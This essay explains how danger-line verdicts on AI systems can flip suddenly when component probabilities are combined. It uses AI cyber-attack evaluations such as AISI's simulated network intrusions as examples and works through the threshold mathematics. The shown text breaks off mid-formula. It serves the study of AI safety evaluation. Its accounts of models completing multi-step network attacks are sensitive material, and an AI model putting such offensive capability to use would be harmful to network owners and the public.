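# Threshold aggregation and sudden jumps in whether AI systems cross danger lines

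## What it means for an AI system to cross a danger line

AI developers and governments often decide how to treat an AI system by checking whether it exceeds a fixed level of capability or risk. If it does, they require stronger safeguards than the ordinary precautions or hold the system back. This yes-or-no result can change from one model to the next even when most of the model's abilities have improved only a little.

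A case from April 2026 shows the pattern. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, had built a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that no model had ever finished. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview then finished it in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The average number of steps completed rose far less abruptly, from 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, to 22 for Mythos Preview. Opus 4.6 was already completing half the steps on average, though it had never finished the attack.

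### Components, rule and cut

A *component probability* is the chance that a system completes one part of a larger task, such as one step of an attack. An *aggregate probability* is the chance that it completes the whole task, calculated from the component probabilities by a stated rule. A *danger line* is a fixed level of capability or risk at which people treat a system as dangerous. The usual term in policy documents is "capability threshold" or "risk threshold".

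A verdict of "dangerous" depends on the components, the rule that combines them, and the yes-or-no cutoff that somebody applies to the result. Much of the disagreement about sudden jumps comes from confusing these three things.

AISI's simulation uses the strictest rule, an *all-steps rule* (or AND gate), under which the attack fails unless every step succeeds. Under an *any-route rule* (or OR gate), one success among several alternatives is enough. A *k-of-n rule* lies between them and requires at least k successes out of n. Actual danger lines tend to mix these rules. In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model counts as "Critical" if it can either, without human help, find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack from start to finish when given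 only a broad goal. This is an any-route rule overall, but within each route several steps must all succeed.

A rule for when a system crosses a danger line may also be factually wrong. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by the research group AI Impacts, discusses an argument that relies on an all-steps rule. The argument is that a machine needs a minimum level of every skill a job involves before it can replace a human, so by the time its weakest skill is good enough, its other skills may be far better than a person's. This predicts that machines able to replace humans will arrive abruptly. AI Impacts replies that a machine seldom has to replace a human in one go, because people can use it for the parts it does well and do the rest themselves, if less efficiently. The same reply applies to attacks. A model that fails at one step out of 32 will never finish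 an attack alone, but a skilled criminal who can do that step by hand may still find the model useful.

A danger line turns a gradual rise into a sudden change of verdict. If a probability rises from 49% to 51%, it crosses a line at 50% and the verdict flips, although almost nothing has changed. Any threshold has this effect, whether or not probabilities are combined. Combining them makes the overall probability rise faster. Suppose an attack has ten equally hard, independent steps. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the whole attack about 35% of the time, while a model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes it about 60% of the time. A difference of five percentage points per step becomes a difference of about twenty-five points for the whole attack, so a line at 50% falls between two models that perform similarly on any single step.

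### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

Some danger lines concern what a model can do, and others concern how much harm to expect from it. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call these capability thresholds and risk thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which a developer considers additional safety measures necessary. A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, the limit might be that the chance of cybercriminals using a system to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. Older industries have used such limits for decades. US aviation rules cap the probability of failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing at one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider a risk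 of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year.

Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds for AI more principled than capability thresholds but harder to use, because estimates of AI risk are still very unreliable. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. Capability is, in their words, an "imperfect proxy" for risk, because harm also depends on how many people want to misuse a model, how competent they are, and how well society has prepared.

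A capability threshold applies to an aggregate measure of the model's own performance, while a risk threshold applies to a broader one that also includes attackers, defenders and physical materials. A model can therefore cross one without crossing the other. It can even cross a risk threshold without changing, if defences weaken or a more capable group gets access to it.

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the think tank CSIS, describes harmful outcomes as gates at various heights and an actor's money, skills and equipment as a ladder with some rungs already in place. AI adds rungs, but the same rungs may bring a state weapons programme up to the gate and leave a novice far below it, since a model can explain uranium enrichment without supplying any centrifuges. CSIS reports two biology results that fit this picture. In one study, non-experts with an advanced model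 had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But a laboratory trial with 153 participants, using models from mid-2025, found no significant effect on whether people completed a multistage procedure. The comparison is rough because these were separate studies of different tasks, but the results are what one would expect if hands-on laboratory work is a *bottleneck*, a component so unlikely to succeed that it keeps the aggregate low regardless of the others.

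Danger lines matter in practice mostly through *if-then commitments*. In a 2024 primer, the Carnegie Endowment described these as promises that if a model has a certain capability, certain safeguards must be in place, with deployment or development delayed if necessary. A commitment can also include a buffer, so that the safeguards are required once tests suggest that the capability is near.

### Four ways a crossing can look sudden

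A change from "no" to "yes" on whether AI systems cross a danger line does not prove that small gains added up. A real jump in one component, feedback from AI into AI research, and infrequent measurement can each leave a similar record, so these explanations need to be distinguished from aggregation.

Aggregation predicts small gains on the parts alongside a large gain on the whole. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security company Irregular, reports something like this pattern in a comparison of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The differences on individual tasks were fairly small: the average success rate rose from 94% to 100% in simulated network attacks, from 85% to 100% in finding and exploiting flaws, and from 51% to 52% in evading detection. Yet Irregular reported a sharp increase in overall cyber capability, and the newer model solved a scenario that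 had defeated every previous OpenAI model. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because a test cannot show how much better the stronger model is when both models score near the top. Some of the differences may be small only because scores cannot exceed 100%.

A real break in progress, which AI Impacts calls a discontinuity, is an advance that pushes some measure well above what past progress would lead one to expect. AI Impacts measures its size by how many years the same improvement would have taken at the earlier rate. There may have been a modest discontinuity in 2026. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests into one index and found Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. The tests mostly concern exploit development, which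 means turning a known flaw into a working attack. Epoch AI could not establish a comparable leap in finding flaws. Companies reported many more flaws after the model's release, but they had also begun to spend much more on looking for them.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, argues in *The AI Security Landscape* that the cyber capabilities of Mythos and its contemporaries follow a long-standing trend and were not an unexpected jump. Its disagreement with those who see a break is partly about which quantity to plot, because exploit development can accelerate while overall cyber capability stays near its earlier trend. Epoch AI's index also doesn't isolate a single component. One of the tests behind the jump gives credit only if the model runs code of its choice on the target, which takes several steps. Some of the apparent break in a component may therefore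 come from aggregating the steps within it.

If AI systems do a growing share of AI research, each generation can help produce the next one faster. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats this feedback loop as plausible enough to plan for. The paper borrows a test in which progress accelerates if a given proportional improvement in AI software yields a more than proportional improvement in the research output that AI then produces, and slows if the yield is less than proportional. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, on the companion website to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on AI risk, compares the loop to nuclear fission. A chain reaction dies out if each neutron produces slightly less than one new neutron on average and grows if it produces slightly more, though the underlying quantity varies smoothly. AI Impacts points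 out that such a loop is not strictly a discontinuity, because each step is only a little faster than the one before. It also doubts that the loop would come to dominate, since positive feedback is common and rarely goes very far. But a smooth acceleration that leaves only a few weeks to prepare safeguards is not much better than a jump.

The last rival explanation for a sudden jump is the timing of the tests. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes how a dangerous capability can follow its warning signs sooner than anyone expected and arrive before the next scheduled test. After its April evaluation, AISI received a later checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this checkpoint finished the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts. If AISI had tested only the later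 checkpoint, its record would have shown a single jump from zero completed attacks to six.

Evaluators can tell these explanations apart by measuring each component separately. If the jump comes purely from aggregation, each component stays on its old trend and only the overall result jumps. A real break appears as an abrupt change in one component's trend. Feedback makes many components accelerate together and keep accelerating. A jump that comes from infrequent testing shrinks once somebody tests the versions in between. However, evaluators often publish only the overall result, and more than one process may be at work. In May 2026, AISI could not say whether the latest models were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

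### Chance in the system and ignorance in the observer

A success rate of 3 in 10 involves two kinds of uncertainty. The first is chance in the system, because the model's choices vary from run to run. It can attack the same network with the same budget and sometimes succeed and sometimes fail. The second is that the observer doesn't know the true success rate after only ten runs. A standard 95% confidence interval for it is about 7% to 65%. More runs would narrow this interval but would not make the model more reliable.

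A 30% chance of success on one attempt can imply very different chances over several attempts. If a model succeeds 30% of the time and each attempt is independent, an attacker who runs it ten times has a 97% chance of at least one success. If the model instead either always succeeds or always fails at the task, and an observer thinks it 30% likely that it always succeeds, the chance of at least one success is 30% whether the attacker runs it once or ten times. Real attacks fall somewhere between these two cases, and a failed attempt may alert the defenders. AISI's simulated network had no active defenders, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms.

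Having only a few test runs also makes it hard to tell when a model has crossed a line. Claude Opus 4.6 failed to finish the 32-step attack in any of its ten runs, but a model with a true success rate of one in ten would also fail all ten about 35% of the time. Part of the apparent jump from never succeeding to sometimes succeeding could therefore be luck. The difference between 3 and 6 successes for the two checkpoints of Mythos Preview could also be luck, since their confidence intervals overlap widely. However, the later checkpoint was also the first model to complete a second AISI simulation, which makes a real improvement more likely.

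Repeating a test removes uncertainty only about the success rate in that test. Little of that uncertainty remained in December 2026, when AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models broke into AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run, and that GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. The implications for real networks are much less certain. Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the models ran with their safeguards switched off and that no human team was responding to the intrusion. A misconfigured router also let a model reach protected machines without first breaking into the outer ones, which in effect removed a step from the attack.

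Some danger lines account for testers' uncertainty. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that after a few days of preliminary tests it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the company's Critical level. It paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements and continued testing. Under a "cannot rule out" standard, a model can trigger safeguards while the best estimate of its ability is still below the line, and the less the testers know, the sooner this happens.

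## How combining many probabilities makes a steep curve

How steeply an aggregate probability rises depends on the rule that combines the component probabilities, how many components there are, and the scale used to measure improvement.

The mathematics is simplest when every component has the same probability of success, p, and the components are independent, meaning that success at one doesn't change the chances of success at the others. Neither assumption fits a real attack very well, and dependence can flatten the curves below. Numbers without a named source come directly from the formulas.

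### Three rules for independent components

Under the all-steps rule the component probabilities multiply, so if each step succeeds with probability p, a task of n steps succeeds with probability P = p^n. With 20 steps, nearly all of the rise in P happens after p passes 0.90. P is about one in a million when p is 0.50, 0.01 when p is 0.80, 0.12 when p is 0.90, 0.36 when p is 0.95 and 0.82 when p is 0.99. Raising p from 0.90 to 0.99 therefore adds 70 percentage points to the task's success rate, while raising it from 0.50 to 0.80 adds about one.

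In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) rearrange the formula to find the longest task that a model can finish with a given success rate s, which is ln(s)/ln(p) steps. At a success rate of 50%, a model with a p of 0.99 can manage about 69 steps and one with a p of 0.995 about 138, so halving the error rate roughly doubles the length. They assume that p stays constant throughout the task and that the model never corrects a mistake. But real agents sometimes recover from errors, and one error can make later ones more likely, as *When Is Smaller Greener?* (2026) points out. The length of a task can also affect p. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), a model got the first 24 steps of a calculation right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the task went on to 48 steps.

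Even so, the basic pattern is easy to find in test results. In one *StepBench* (2026) test, models put the shuffled steps of a procedure back in order. The share of procedures that GPT-5.6 Sol ordered exactly right fell from 86.8% for two steps to 33.1% for nine or more, while a score that gives credit for nearly correct orders fell only from 86.8 to 76.6.

Under the any-route rule, the whole fails only if all m routes fail, so P = 1 − (1 − p)^m. With 20 routes, P is 0.18 when p is 0.01, 0.64 when p is 0.05 and 0.88 when p is 0.10. This is the all-steps curve flipped vertically and horizontally, so most of the rise is now in the first tenth of the range. An attacker with 20 possible ways in faces an any-route rule, while the defender faces an all-steps rule because they have to block all 20.

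A k-of-n rule requires at least k successes. The chance of exactly j successes is C(n,j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n−j), where C(n,j) is the number of ways to choose j components out of n. P is the sum of these chances for every j from k up to n, which statisticians call a binomial tail. Setting k equal to n gives the all-steps rule, and setting k to 1 gives the any-route rule. In between, the rise moves towards the middle of the range:

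| Component probability p | All 20 of 20 | At least 15 of 20 | At least 75 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | below 0.001 | 0.13 | 0.001 |
| 0.7 | below 0.001 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| 0.9 | 0.12 | 0.99 | above 0.999 |

The last two columns require the same share of successes, three quarters, but the curve for 100 components is much steeper. We can measure steepness by the *window*, the range of p over which P goes from 10% to 90%. The window is about 25 percentage points wide for 15 of 20 (from about 0.585 to 0.834) and 11 points wide for 75 of 100 (from about 0.686 to 0.797). Having five times as many components narrows the window by a factor of about 2.2, the square root of five.

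The square root appears because the share of components that succeed varies around p with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). The chance of reaching the required share rises from near 0 to near 1 as p moves from a few standard deviations below that share to a few above it, so the window narrows roughly as 1/√n. *Searching for (sharp) thresholds in random structures* (Perkins, 2024) illustrates this with coins that each land heads with probability p. The chance of getting heads on at least a third of N flips jumps from near 0 to near 1 as p passes 1/3, within an interval of order 1/√N.

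### Where the slope comes from

A single formula gives the slope of all these curves. It applies to any *monotone* rule, which is a rule under which an extra success can never make the whole fail. A component is *decisive* on a given occasion if its own success or failure settles the outcome, given how all the others have turned out. (Mathematicians say "pivotal", and they call the chance of being decisive the component's "influence".) The Margulis-Russo formula, which Margulis and Russo found independently, states that the slope of the aggregate is the sum of these chances:

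dP/dp = I₁ + I₂ + … + Iₙ

Here I₁ is the chance that component 1 is decisive, and so on.

Garban and Steif (2011) give a short proof in *Noise sensitivity of Boolean functions and percolation*. It starts by giving each component its own probability. If component 1 has probability p₁, the whole can succeed in two ways. Either the other components already guarantee success, in which case p₁ makes no difference, or component 1 is decisive and succeeds, which happens with probability p₁ × I₁. So P is a fixed amount plus p₁ × I₁, and a small increase in p₁ raises P by I₁ times that increase. When all the component probabilities rise together, these effects add up.

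Under the all-steps rule, a step is decisive only if all the other steps succeed, which has probability p^(n−1). With 20 steps and a p of 0.95, this probability is 0.38 for each step, and the slope is 20 times that, or about 7.5. Near this point, raising every step's success rate by one percentage point raises the overall success rate by about 7.5 points. If p is 0.5, each step is decisive only about twice in a million attempts. Early improvement therefore seems wasted, because fixing one step rarely helps when another would have failed anyway.

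Under a 15-of-20 rule, a component is decisive when exactly 14 of the other 19 succeed. If each component's probability of success, p, is 0.75, the chance of that is 0.20, and the slope is 4.0. Under a 75-of-100 rule at the same p, the chance is only 0.09, but there are five times as many components, so the slope is 9.2. As a k-of-n rule grows, each component is less likely to be decisive, but the sum of these chances, which is the slope, increases.

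At the middle of the range, where p is 1/2, no monotone rule has a steeper slope than simple majority, whose slope grows only as √n. Garban and Steif's lecture notes include this result as an exercise. Near the ends of the range, the slope can be much steeper. For example, an all-steps rule has a slope of roughly 0.37n when p is 1 − 1/n, as in the 20-step task at 0.95.

### When a narrow window is guaranteed

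Friedgut and Kalai (1996) proved in *Every monotone graph property has a sharp threshold* that monotone, symmetric rules must have narrow windows when their components are independent and share the same p. If P exceeds some small number ε at a given p, then P exceeds 1 − ε once the component probability reaches p + c × log(1/2ε)/log n, where c is the same constant for every such rule. The width of the window therefore shrinks toward zero as n grows.

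Symmetry here means that no component has a special position. For any two components, some rearrangement of all the components must move the first into the second's place and leave the rule unchanged. The three rules above are symmetric because reordering their components in any way leaves them unchanged. A mixed rule such as "at least one of ten routes, each with five steps that must all succeed" is also symmetric, because swapping routes or swapping steps within a route leaves it unchanged.

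The proof takes only a few lines if one accepts an earlier theorem by Jeff Kahn, Kalai and Nathan Linial, which later work extended to every value of p. Lepsveridze and Lin (2025), in *Optimal Thresholds for Monotone Non-Boolean Functions*, set it out:

1. Whatever the rule, at least one component is decisive with probability at least c × P(1 − P) × (log n)/n, for some constant c.
2. Symmetry makes all the components equally likely to be decisive, so together their chances sum to at least c × P(1 − P) × log n.
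3. By the Margulis-Russo formula, this sum is the slope of P.

*Sharp threshold phenomena in statistical physics* (Duminil-Copin, 2018) shows how to turn a bound on the slope into a bound on the window. The slope divided by P(1 − P) is the rate at which the log-odds, ln(P/(1 − P)), increase with p. A rise in P from 10% to 90% increases the log-odds by 4.4, so the window can be no wider than 4.4/(c × log n). Lepsveridze and Lin also extend the result to components with more than two possible outcomes, and the window still shrinks as 1/log n.

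However, this guarantee is very weak for the number of components in a danger line. Rossignol (2005), in *Threshold for Monotone Symmetric Properties Through a Logarithmic Sobolev Inequality*, worked out the best general constant, which limits the window to at most about log((1 − ε)/ε)/log n for very large n. Even with that formula, guaranteeing a window no wider than ten percentage points would take about 3.5 billion components. The theorem therefore gives no useful bound for an attack with 20 or 30 steps, though the actual window may be narrow.

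The guarantee can't be improved much without further assumptions, because some symmetric rules do have windows of order 1/log n. The standard example is the "tribes" rule, which divides the components into blocks and is met when every component in at least one block succeeds. OpenAI's definition of a Critical cyber capability has a similar shape, with alternative routes that each contain several steps. With ten routes of five steps each, P goes from 10% to 90% as p goes from 0.40 to 0.73, a window of 33 points. A rule that needs any 25 of the same 50 components to succeed has a window of about 18 points. The steepness of a particular danger line therefore has to be calculated from its own rule.

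### Steepness depends on the scale

The windows so far have been measured in percentage points of p, which makes long chains of steps look very steep. The chance of completing a 20-step task goes from 10% to 90% as p rises from 0.891 to 0.995, a window of about ten points. For 100 steps, the window is about two points, from 0.977 to 0.999.

But gaining two percentage points may take a long time when p is already close to 1. Going from 0.98 to 0.99 halves the error rate, just as going from 0.80 to 0.90 does. If developers tend to cut errors by a constant proportion each year, it makes sense to track the error rate per step, e = 1 − p, and to measure progress by the number of times e halves.

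The probability that all n steps succeed, P = p^n, is close to exp(−ne) when the error rate per step, e, is small. P is then 10% when ne is 2.30 and 90% when ne is 0.105. The ratio between these two values is ln(0.1)/ln(0.9), or about 22, so the error rate per step must fall about 22-fold for P to rise from 10% to 90%, whatever the number of steps. (The exact figure is slightly lower for short chains, at 20.7 for 20 steps and 21.6 for 100.) A 22-fold fall is about 4.5 halvings, which takes about 18 months if errors halve every four months.

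Each halving of the error rate replaces P with its square root. Starting from 10%, successive halvings raise P to about 32%, 56%, 75%, 87% and 93%. The largest gain from a single halving is about 25 points, when P goes from 25% to 50%. That is enough to take a model across a danger line in one release, but it is much smaller than a jump from near zero to near-certainty. For an all-steps rule alone to produce such a jump, a developer would need to cut errors much faster or release models much less often.

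Lengthening the chain delays the rise but doesn't make it quicker on this scale. Doubling the number of steps has the same effect on P as doubling the error rate, so one more halving of the error rate offsets it, and the whole curve moves four months later without changing shape. A single step goes from 10% to 90% success faster than a chain does, because its error rate only has to fall nine-fold, from 90% to 10%, which takes 3.2 halvings, or about 13 months.

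Which scale is appropriate depends on how the components actually improve, which is an empirical question. The formula P = p^n holds on both scales. Sinha and colleagues show that the length of task a model can finish could grow exponentially even while the gains in accuracy per step shrink. An error rate that halves steadily produces this pattern. Accuracy goes from 90% to 95% and then to 97.5%, while the number of steps the model can finish roughly doubles each time.

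### Coarse and sharp thresholds

Mathematicians who study random structures measure sharpness in different ways. Perkins defines the *critical probability* as the value of p at which P is one half. A rule then has a *sharp threshold* if the window becomes negligible relative to the critical probability as n grows, and a *coarse threshold* otherwise. Others, such as Kalai and Lifshitz (2025) in *On Shapley Values and Threshold Intervals*, use the window's absolute width and call a threshold sharp if its length in p goes to zero.

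The difference matters for the all-steps rule. Measured by each step's probability of success, the window shrinks roughly as 2.2/n while the critical probability approaches 1, so the threshold is sharp on either definition. But the threshold is coarse when the chain's failure is plotted against each step's error rate. The critical error rate is about 0.69/n and the window runs from 0.105/n to 2.3/n, so the window is about three times as wide as the critical error rate, however long the chain. The 22-fold result is the ratio between the two ends of this window.

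A threshold is sharp in the relative sense if its window shrinks relative to the critical probability as the system grows, so a narrow window alone is not enough. Consider a network of n points in which each pair is linked with probability p. According to Rossignol, the network becomes connected when p is near (log n)/n, within a window of order 1/n. This threshold is sharp because the critical probability is larger than the window by a factor that grows as log n. The chain of n steps also has a window of order 1/n in its error rate, but its threshold is not sharp in this sense because its critical error rate is also of order 1/n.

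Friedgut and Kalai's theorem applies to the all-steps rule, which is monotone and symmetric, but it limits only the absolute width of the window. It guarantees a sharp threshold in the relative sense only when the critical probability also stays away from 0 and 1, a condition that *Hypergraph Removal Lemmas via Robust Sharp Threshold Theorems* (2018) states. A long chain does not meet this condition because the error rate it can tolerate goes to zero as n grows. The network does not meet it either, but its threshold is still sharp, so each rule that fails the condition needs its own calculation.

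The figure of 22 is also a general limit. Perkins gives a short proof of a theorem by Béla Bollobás and Andrew Thomason that can be applied here to failures. Suppose that at some error rate a system has a 10% chance of breaking down, under any monotone rule. Make 22 independent draws of which components fail, and count a component as failed if it fails in any of them. Each component's failure rate is then at most 22 times what it was. The system works only if none of the 22 draws would have broken it on its own, and the chance of that is at most 0.9^22, or just under 10%. So a 22-fold change in the error rate is always enough to go from 90% success to 10% or the reverse, as long as the components are independent and share one error rate. The all-steps rule needs almost the full 22-fold change, so it is about as gradual as a monotone rule can be, measured by proportional change in the error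 rate.

K-of-n rules behave differently when k is a fixed share of n, such as three quarters. The table shows the change needed to go from 10% to 90%, and how long that takes if errors halve every four months.

| Rule | Window in p | Fall in error rate | Halvings | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 0.10 to 0.90 | 9-fold | 3.2 | 13 |
| All 20 of 20 | 0.891 to 0.995 | 21-fold | 4.4 | 17 |
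| All 100 of 100 | 0.977 to 0.999 | 22-fold | 4.4 | 18 |
| 15 of 20 | 0.585 to 0.834 | 2.5-fold | 1.3 | 5 |
| 75 of 100 | 0.686 to 0.797 | 1.5-fold | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| 750 of 1,000 | 0.732 to 0.767 | 1.15-fold | 0.2 | 0.8 |

With a k-of-n rule, adding components makes the rise quicker, whether measured in percentage points, halvings of the error rate, or months. The window in which the rise happens narrows around a fixed point in the middle of the range. Any smooth scale is nearly a straight line over a short enough interval, so changing the scale can stretch the window only by a constant factor. With an all-steps rule, the window moves towards p = 1 as it narrows, and the error scale stretches without limit there, which exactly offsets the narrowing.

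Some tasks fall between these cases because they can tolerate a fixed number of failures, however long the task is. If a long chain can tolerate two failed steps, P rises from 10% to 90% when the error rate falls only about 4.8-fold, which takes roughly nine months. Allowing one independent second try at each step has nearly the same effect, because it changes the error rate from e to e². Both kinds of tolerance make the crossing earlier and more sudden. This makes the crossing somewhat harder to forecast, since an agent that learns to notice and repair its mistakes moves to a steeper curve as well as further along the curve.

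### Bottlenecks and unequal components

Some rules have no sharp threshold on any smooth scale, even with a thousand components. In the extreme case, the whole succeeds if and only if component 1 succeeds. That component is always decisive and the others never are, so the slope is exactly 1. P equals p, and the window is 80 percentage points wide however many other components there are. Rossignol uses this rule as the example of a threshold that is not narrow. More generally, *Hypergraph Removal Lemmas via Robust Sharp Threshold Theorems* notes that every monotone rule that depends on a fixed number of components has a coarse threshold.

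The converse is also roughly true. Duminil-Copin remarks that a property without a sharp threshold must essentially depend on a limited number of components. Keevash, Lifshitz and colleagues (2021), in *Global hypercontractivity and its applications*, call a rule "local" if a small number of components can significantly influence the outcome and "global" if a small number can change it only with negligible probability. Global rules have sharp thresholds. Perkins adds that a threshold can be coarse because the presence or absence of some small pattern settles the outcome. The all-steps rule is an example when one counts failures, since a single failed step, the smallest possible pattern, settles the outcome.

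Kalai and Lifshitz discuss an exact test for whether a threshold is sharp in the absolute sense. If all the components start as failures and become successes one at a time in random order, the whole eventually succeeds. A component's Shapley value, a measure from cooperative game theory, is the chance that its change makes the whole succeed. The Shapley values of all the components sum to 1. Kalai had already shown that, among rules with a critical probability of one half, the threshold is sharp exactly when the largest Shapley value goes to zero as n grows. The new paper shows how fast the window must then narrow, without requiring symmetry.

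One of their examples shows that a component can be decisive nearly all the time at one value of p without being a bottleneck. In a vote among n people, the majority wins unless the margin is below n^(2/3) votes, and then the first voter decides alone. When p is 1/2, the margin is almost always that small, so the first voter is almost always decisive. But as n grows, margins that small occur only in an ever narrower range of p around 1/2. Outside that range the majority decides, so the threshold is still sharp. A component can keep the curve gradual only if it is decisive over a wide range of p.

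Even under a symmetric rule, unequal probabilities can create a bottleneck. The all-steps rule treats all steps alike, but Friedgut and Kalai's theorem also requires every component to have the same p. Suppose nineteen steps each have a 0.95 probability of success and the twentieth has a probability of 0.05. The whole task then succeeds 1.9% of the time. Raising the nineteen steps to 0.99 increases this to only 4.1%, and making them perfect increases it to 5%, because a task that requires every step can't be more likely to succeed than its least likely step. Without the twentieth step, the same improvement from 0.95 to 0.99 would have raised the task's success rate from 38% to 83%.

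Improving the nineteen steps still matters because it makes the overall probability of success more sensitive to the bottleneck. With those steps at 0.99, raising the bottleneck from 0.05 to 0.50 raises the overall probability from 4% to 41%. With them at 0.95, the same change would raise it to only 19%. An evaluator who looked only at the overall probability would see a long flat stretch, then a rise about 0.83 times as large as the bottleneck's. So if hands-on laboratory work is the bottleneck in biological misuse, as the studies that CSIS reports seem to suggest, better answers to written questions may barely change the overall probability while making it much more sensitive to progress in laboratory work.

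Reliability engineers use Birnbaum importance, which the statistician Z. W. Birnbaum introduced in the late 1960s, to decide which component to improve. A component's importance is the slope of P with respect to that component's probability alone. By the argument behind the Margulis-Russo formula, this equals the probability that the component is decisive. Szajowski and Średnicka (2021), in *Operation comfort vs. the importance of system components*, calculate it for three components with reliabilities of 0.95, 0.99 and 0.96. If all three must work, the system works with probability 0.903 and the importances are 0.950, 0.912 and 0.941, so the weakest component matters most. If any one of them is enough, the system works with probability 0.99998 and the importances are 0.0004, 0.002 and 0.0005, so the strongest matters most. In this second case a component is decisive only when all the others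 fail, which is most likely for the strongest component because the others are the two weakest.

*Component Importance Based on Dependence Measures* (2016) extends this pattern to larger systems. If a component must work alongside a group of others, it is at least as important as any component in the group that is more reliable than it is. If it can replace the whole group, it is at least as important as any component in the group that is less reliable.

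These comparisons assume that a percentage point is equally hard to gain everywhere, which it probably isn't. Under the all-steps rule, raising any step by 1% of its current value raises the combined probability by 1%, so equal proportional gains matter equally. The bottleneck is still important because it has more room to rise. A step at 0.05 can in principle improve twentyfold, while a step at 0.95 can improve by only about 5%.

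### The final cut

None of these curves actually jumps, however narrow the window. For a finite number of components, P is a polynomial in p, as Perkins notes, and is therefore continuous. An attack with 32 steps can have a steep curve but not a jump, which requires infinitely many components. Duminil-Copin gives the example of an infinite square grid in which each link is kept with probability p. The chance that an infinite connected cluster exists is 0 below a critical value of p and 1 above it. Physicists describe the freezing of water in similar terms.

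Only the danger line creates an actual discontinuity. For a 20-step task and a line at 50%, the verdict changes at p = 0.966. Models with p = 0.965 and p = 0.967 finish the task 49% and 51% of the time, so they get opposite verdicts despite differing by only 0.2 percentage points per step.

The curve's steepness at the crossing also depends on where the line is set. Under the all-steps rule the slope is n × P/p, where n is the number of steps, P is the success rate on the whole task and p is the success rate on each step. For the 20-step task, the slope is about 10 at a line of 50% but only 1.2 at a line of 5%, so a model crosses a low line while P is rising only slightly faster than p. The curve gets steeper after that crossing. Halving the error rate once raises the success rate from 5% to about 22%, and halving it again raises the success rate to about 47%.

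## What changes when the components rise and fall together

The curves so far are calculated as if success at one component were unrelated to success at another. That is rarely true of AI systems. A model that understands computer networks well will tend to be better at mapping a network, stealing passwords and moving between machines, because all three tasks draw on the same knowledge. Anything that affects several components in this way is called a *shared factor*, and it makes them rise and fall together.

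Estimates can share a factor too. Suppose an analyst puts the chance of success at 0.8 for each of ten steps, assuming that the target installs its security updates promptly. If the target doesn't, all ten estimates are too low.

### What separate probabilities leave open

If we know only the probability of each step, the chance that all of them succeed can lie anywhere within a range. The least likely step sets the upper limit, as a bottleneck does. The lower limit is 1 minus the sum of the failure probabilities (or 0, if that is negative), because the risk that something goes wrong is greatest when no two failures ever coincide. For n steps, these limits (the Fréchet bounds) are:

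max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P ≤ min(p₁, …, pₙ)

If a task has ten independent steps and each succeeds 80% of the time, all ten succeed in 11% of attempts. If every attempt that passes one step also passes the others, all ten succeed in 80% of attempts. The rate can also be zero if the failures are spread across attempts, because ten steps that each fail 20% of the time produce more than enough failures for every attempt to include at least one.

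The range narrows when failures are rare. If each of ten steps succeeds 99% of the time, all ten succeed between 90% and 99% of the time, or 90.4% if the steps are independent. Under an any-route rule, the probability of success is at least that of the best single route and at most the sum of all the routes' probabilities, capped at 1. Ten routes that each succeed 5% of the time therefore give between 5% and 50%, or 40% if the routes are independent.

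Multiplying separate estimates can seriously understate a danger that requires every step to succeed. Suppose an analyst thinks a new model is equally likely to have a 95% or a 65% success rate, with the same rate applying to all ten steps of a task. The average rate is 80%, and multiplying ten of these averages gives about 11%. But the model would complete the whole task about 60% of the time at the higher rate and 1% at the lower rate, so the analyst should expect about 31%, nearly three times as much. The product is too low because the chance of completing n steps, p^n, curves upward as the success rate p rises, so the higher rate adds more to the average than the lower rate takes away. Any uncertainty about a success rate that all the steps share has the same effect.

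When the steps are alternatives, assuming independence instead overstates the chance of success. Suppose the good and bad cases are equally likely, and each of ten routes works 35% of the time in the good case and 5% in the bad case. Treating the routes as independent, each with the average 20% chance of working, gives an 89% chance that at least one works. The correct figure is 69%, because in the bad case every route is unlikely to work.

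Components can also be negatively correlated. A model that uses most of its available resources on one step may have little left for the rest, and multiplying the success rates of the individual steps then overstates the chance of finishing.

### The one-factor model

Banks face the same problem with loans. A recession can make many borrowers default together, so a large portfolio is less safe than it would be if borrowers defaulted independently. *The Distribution of Loan Portfolio Value* (Vasicek, 2002) models this with only one extra number, the correlation ρ (rho). The model also applies to AI if component successes replace loan defaults.

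Give each component i a hidden score:

Xᵢ = √ρ × Y + √(1 − ρ) × Zᵢ

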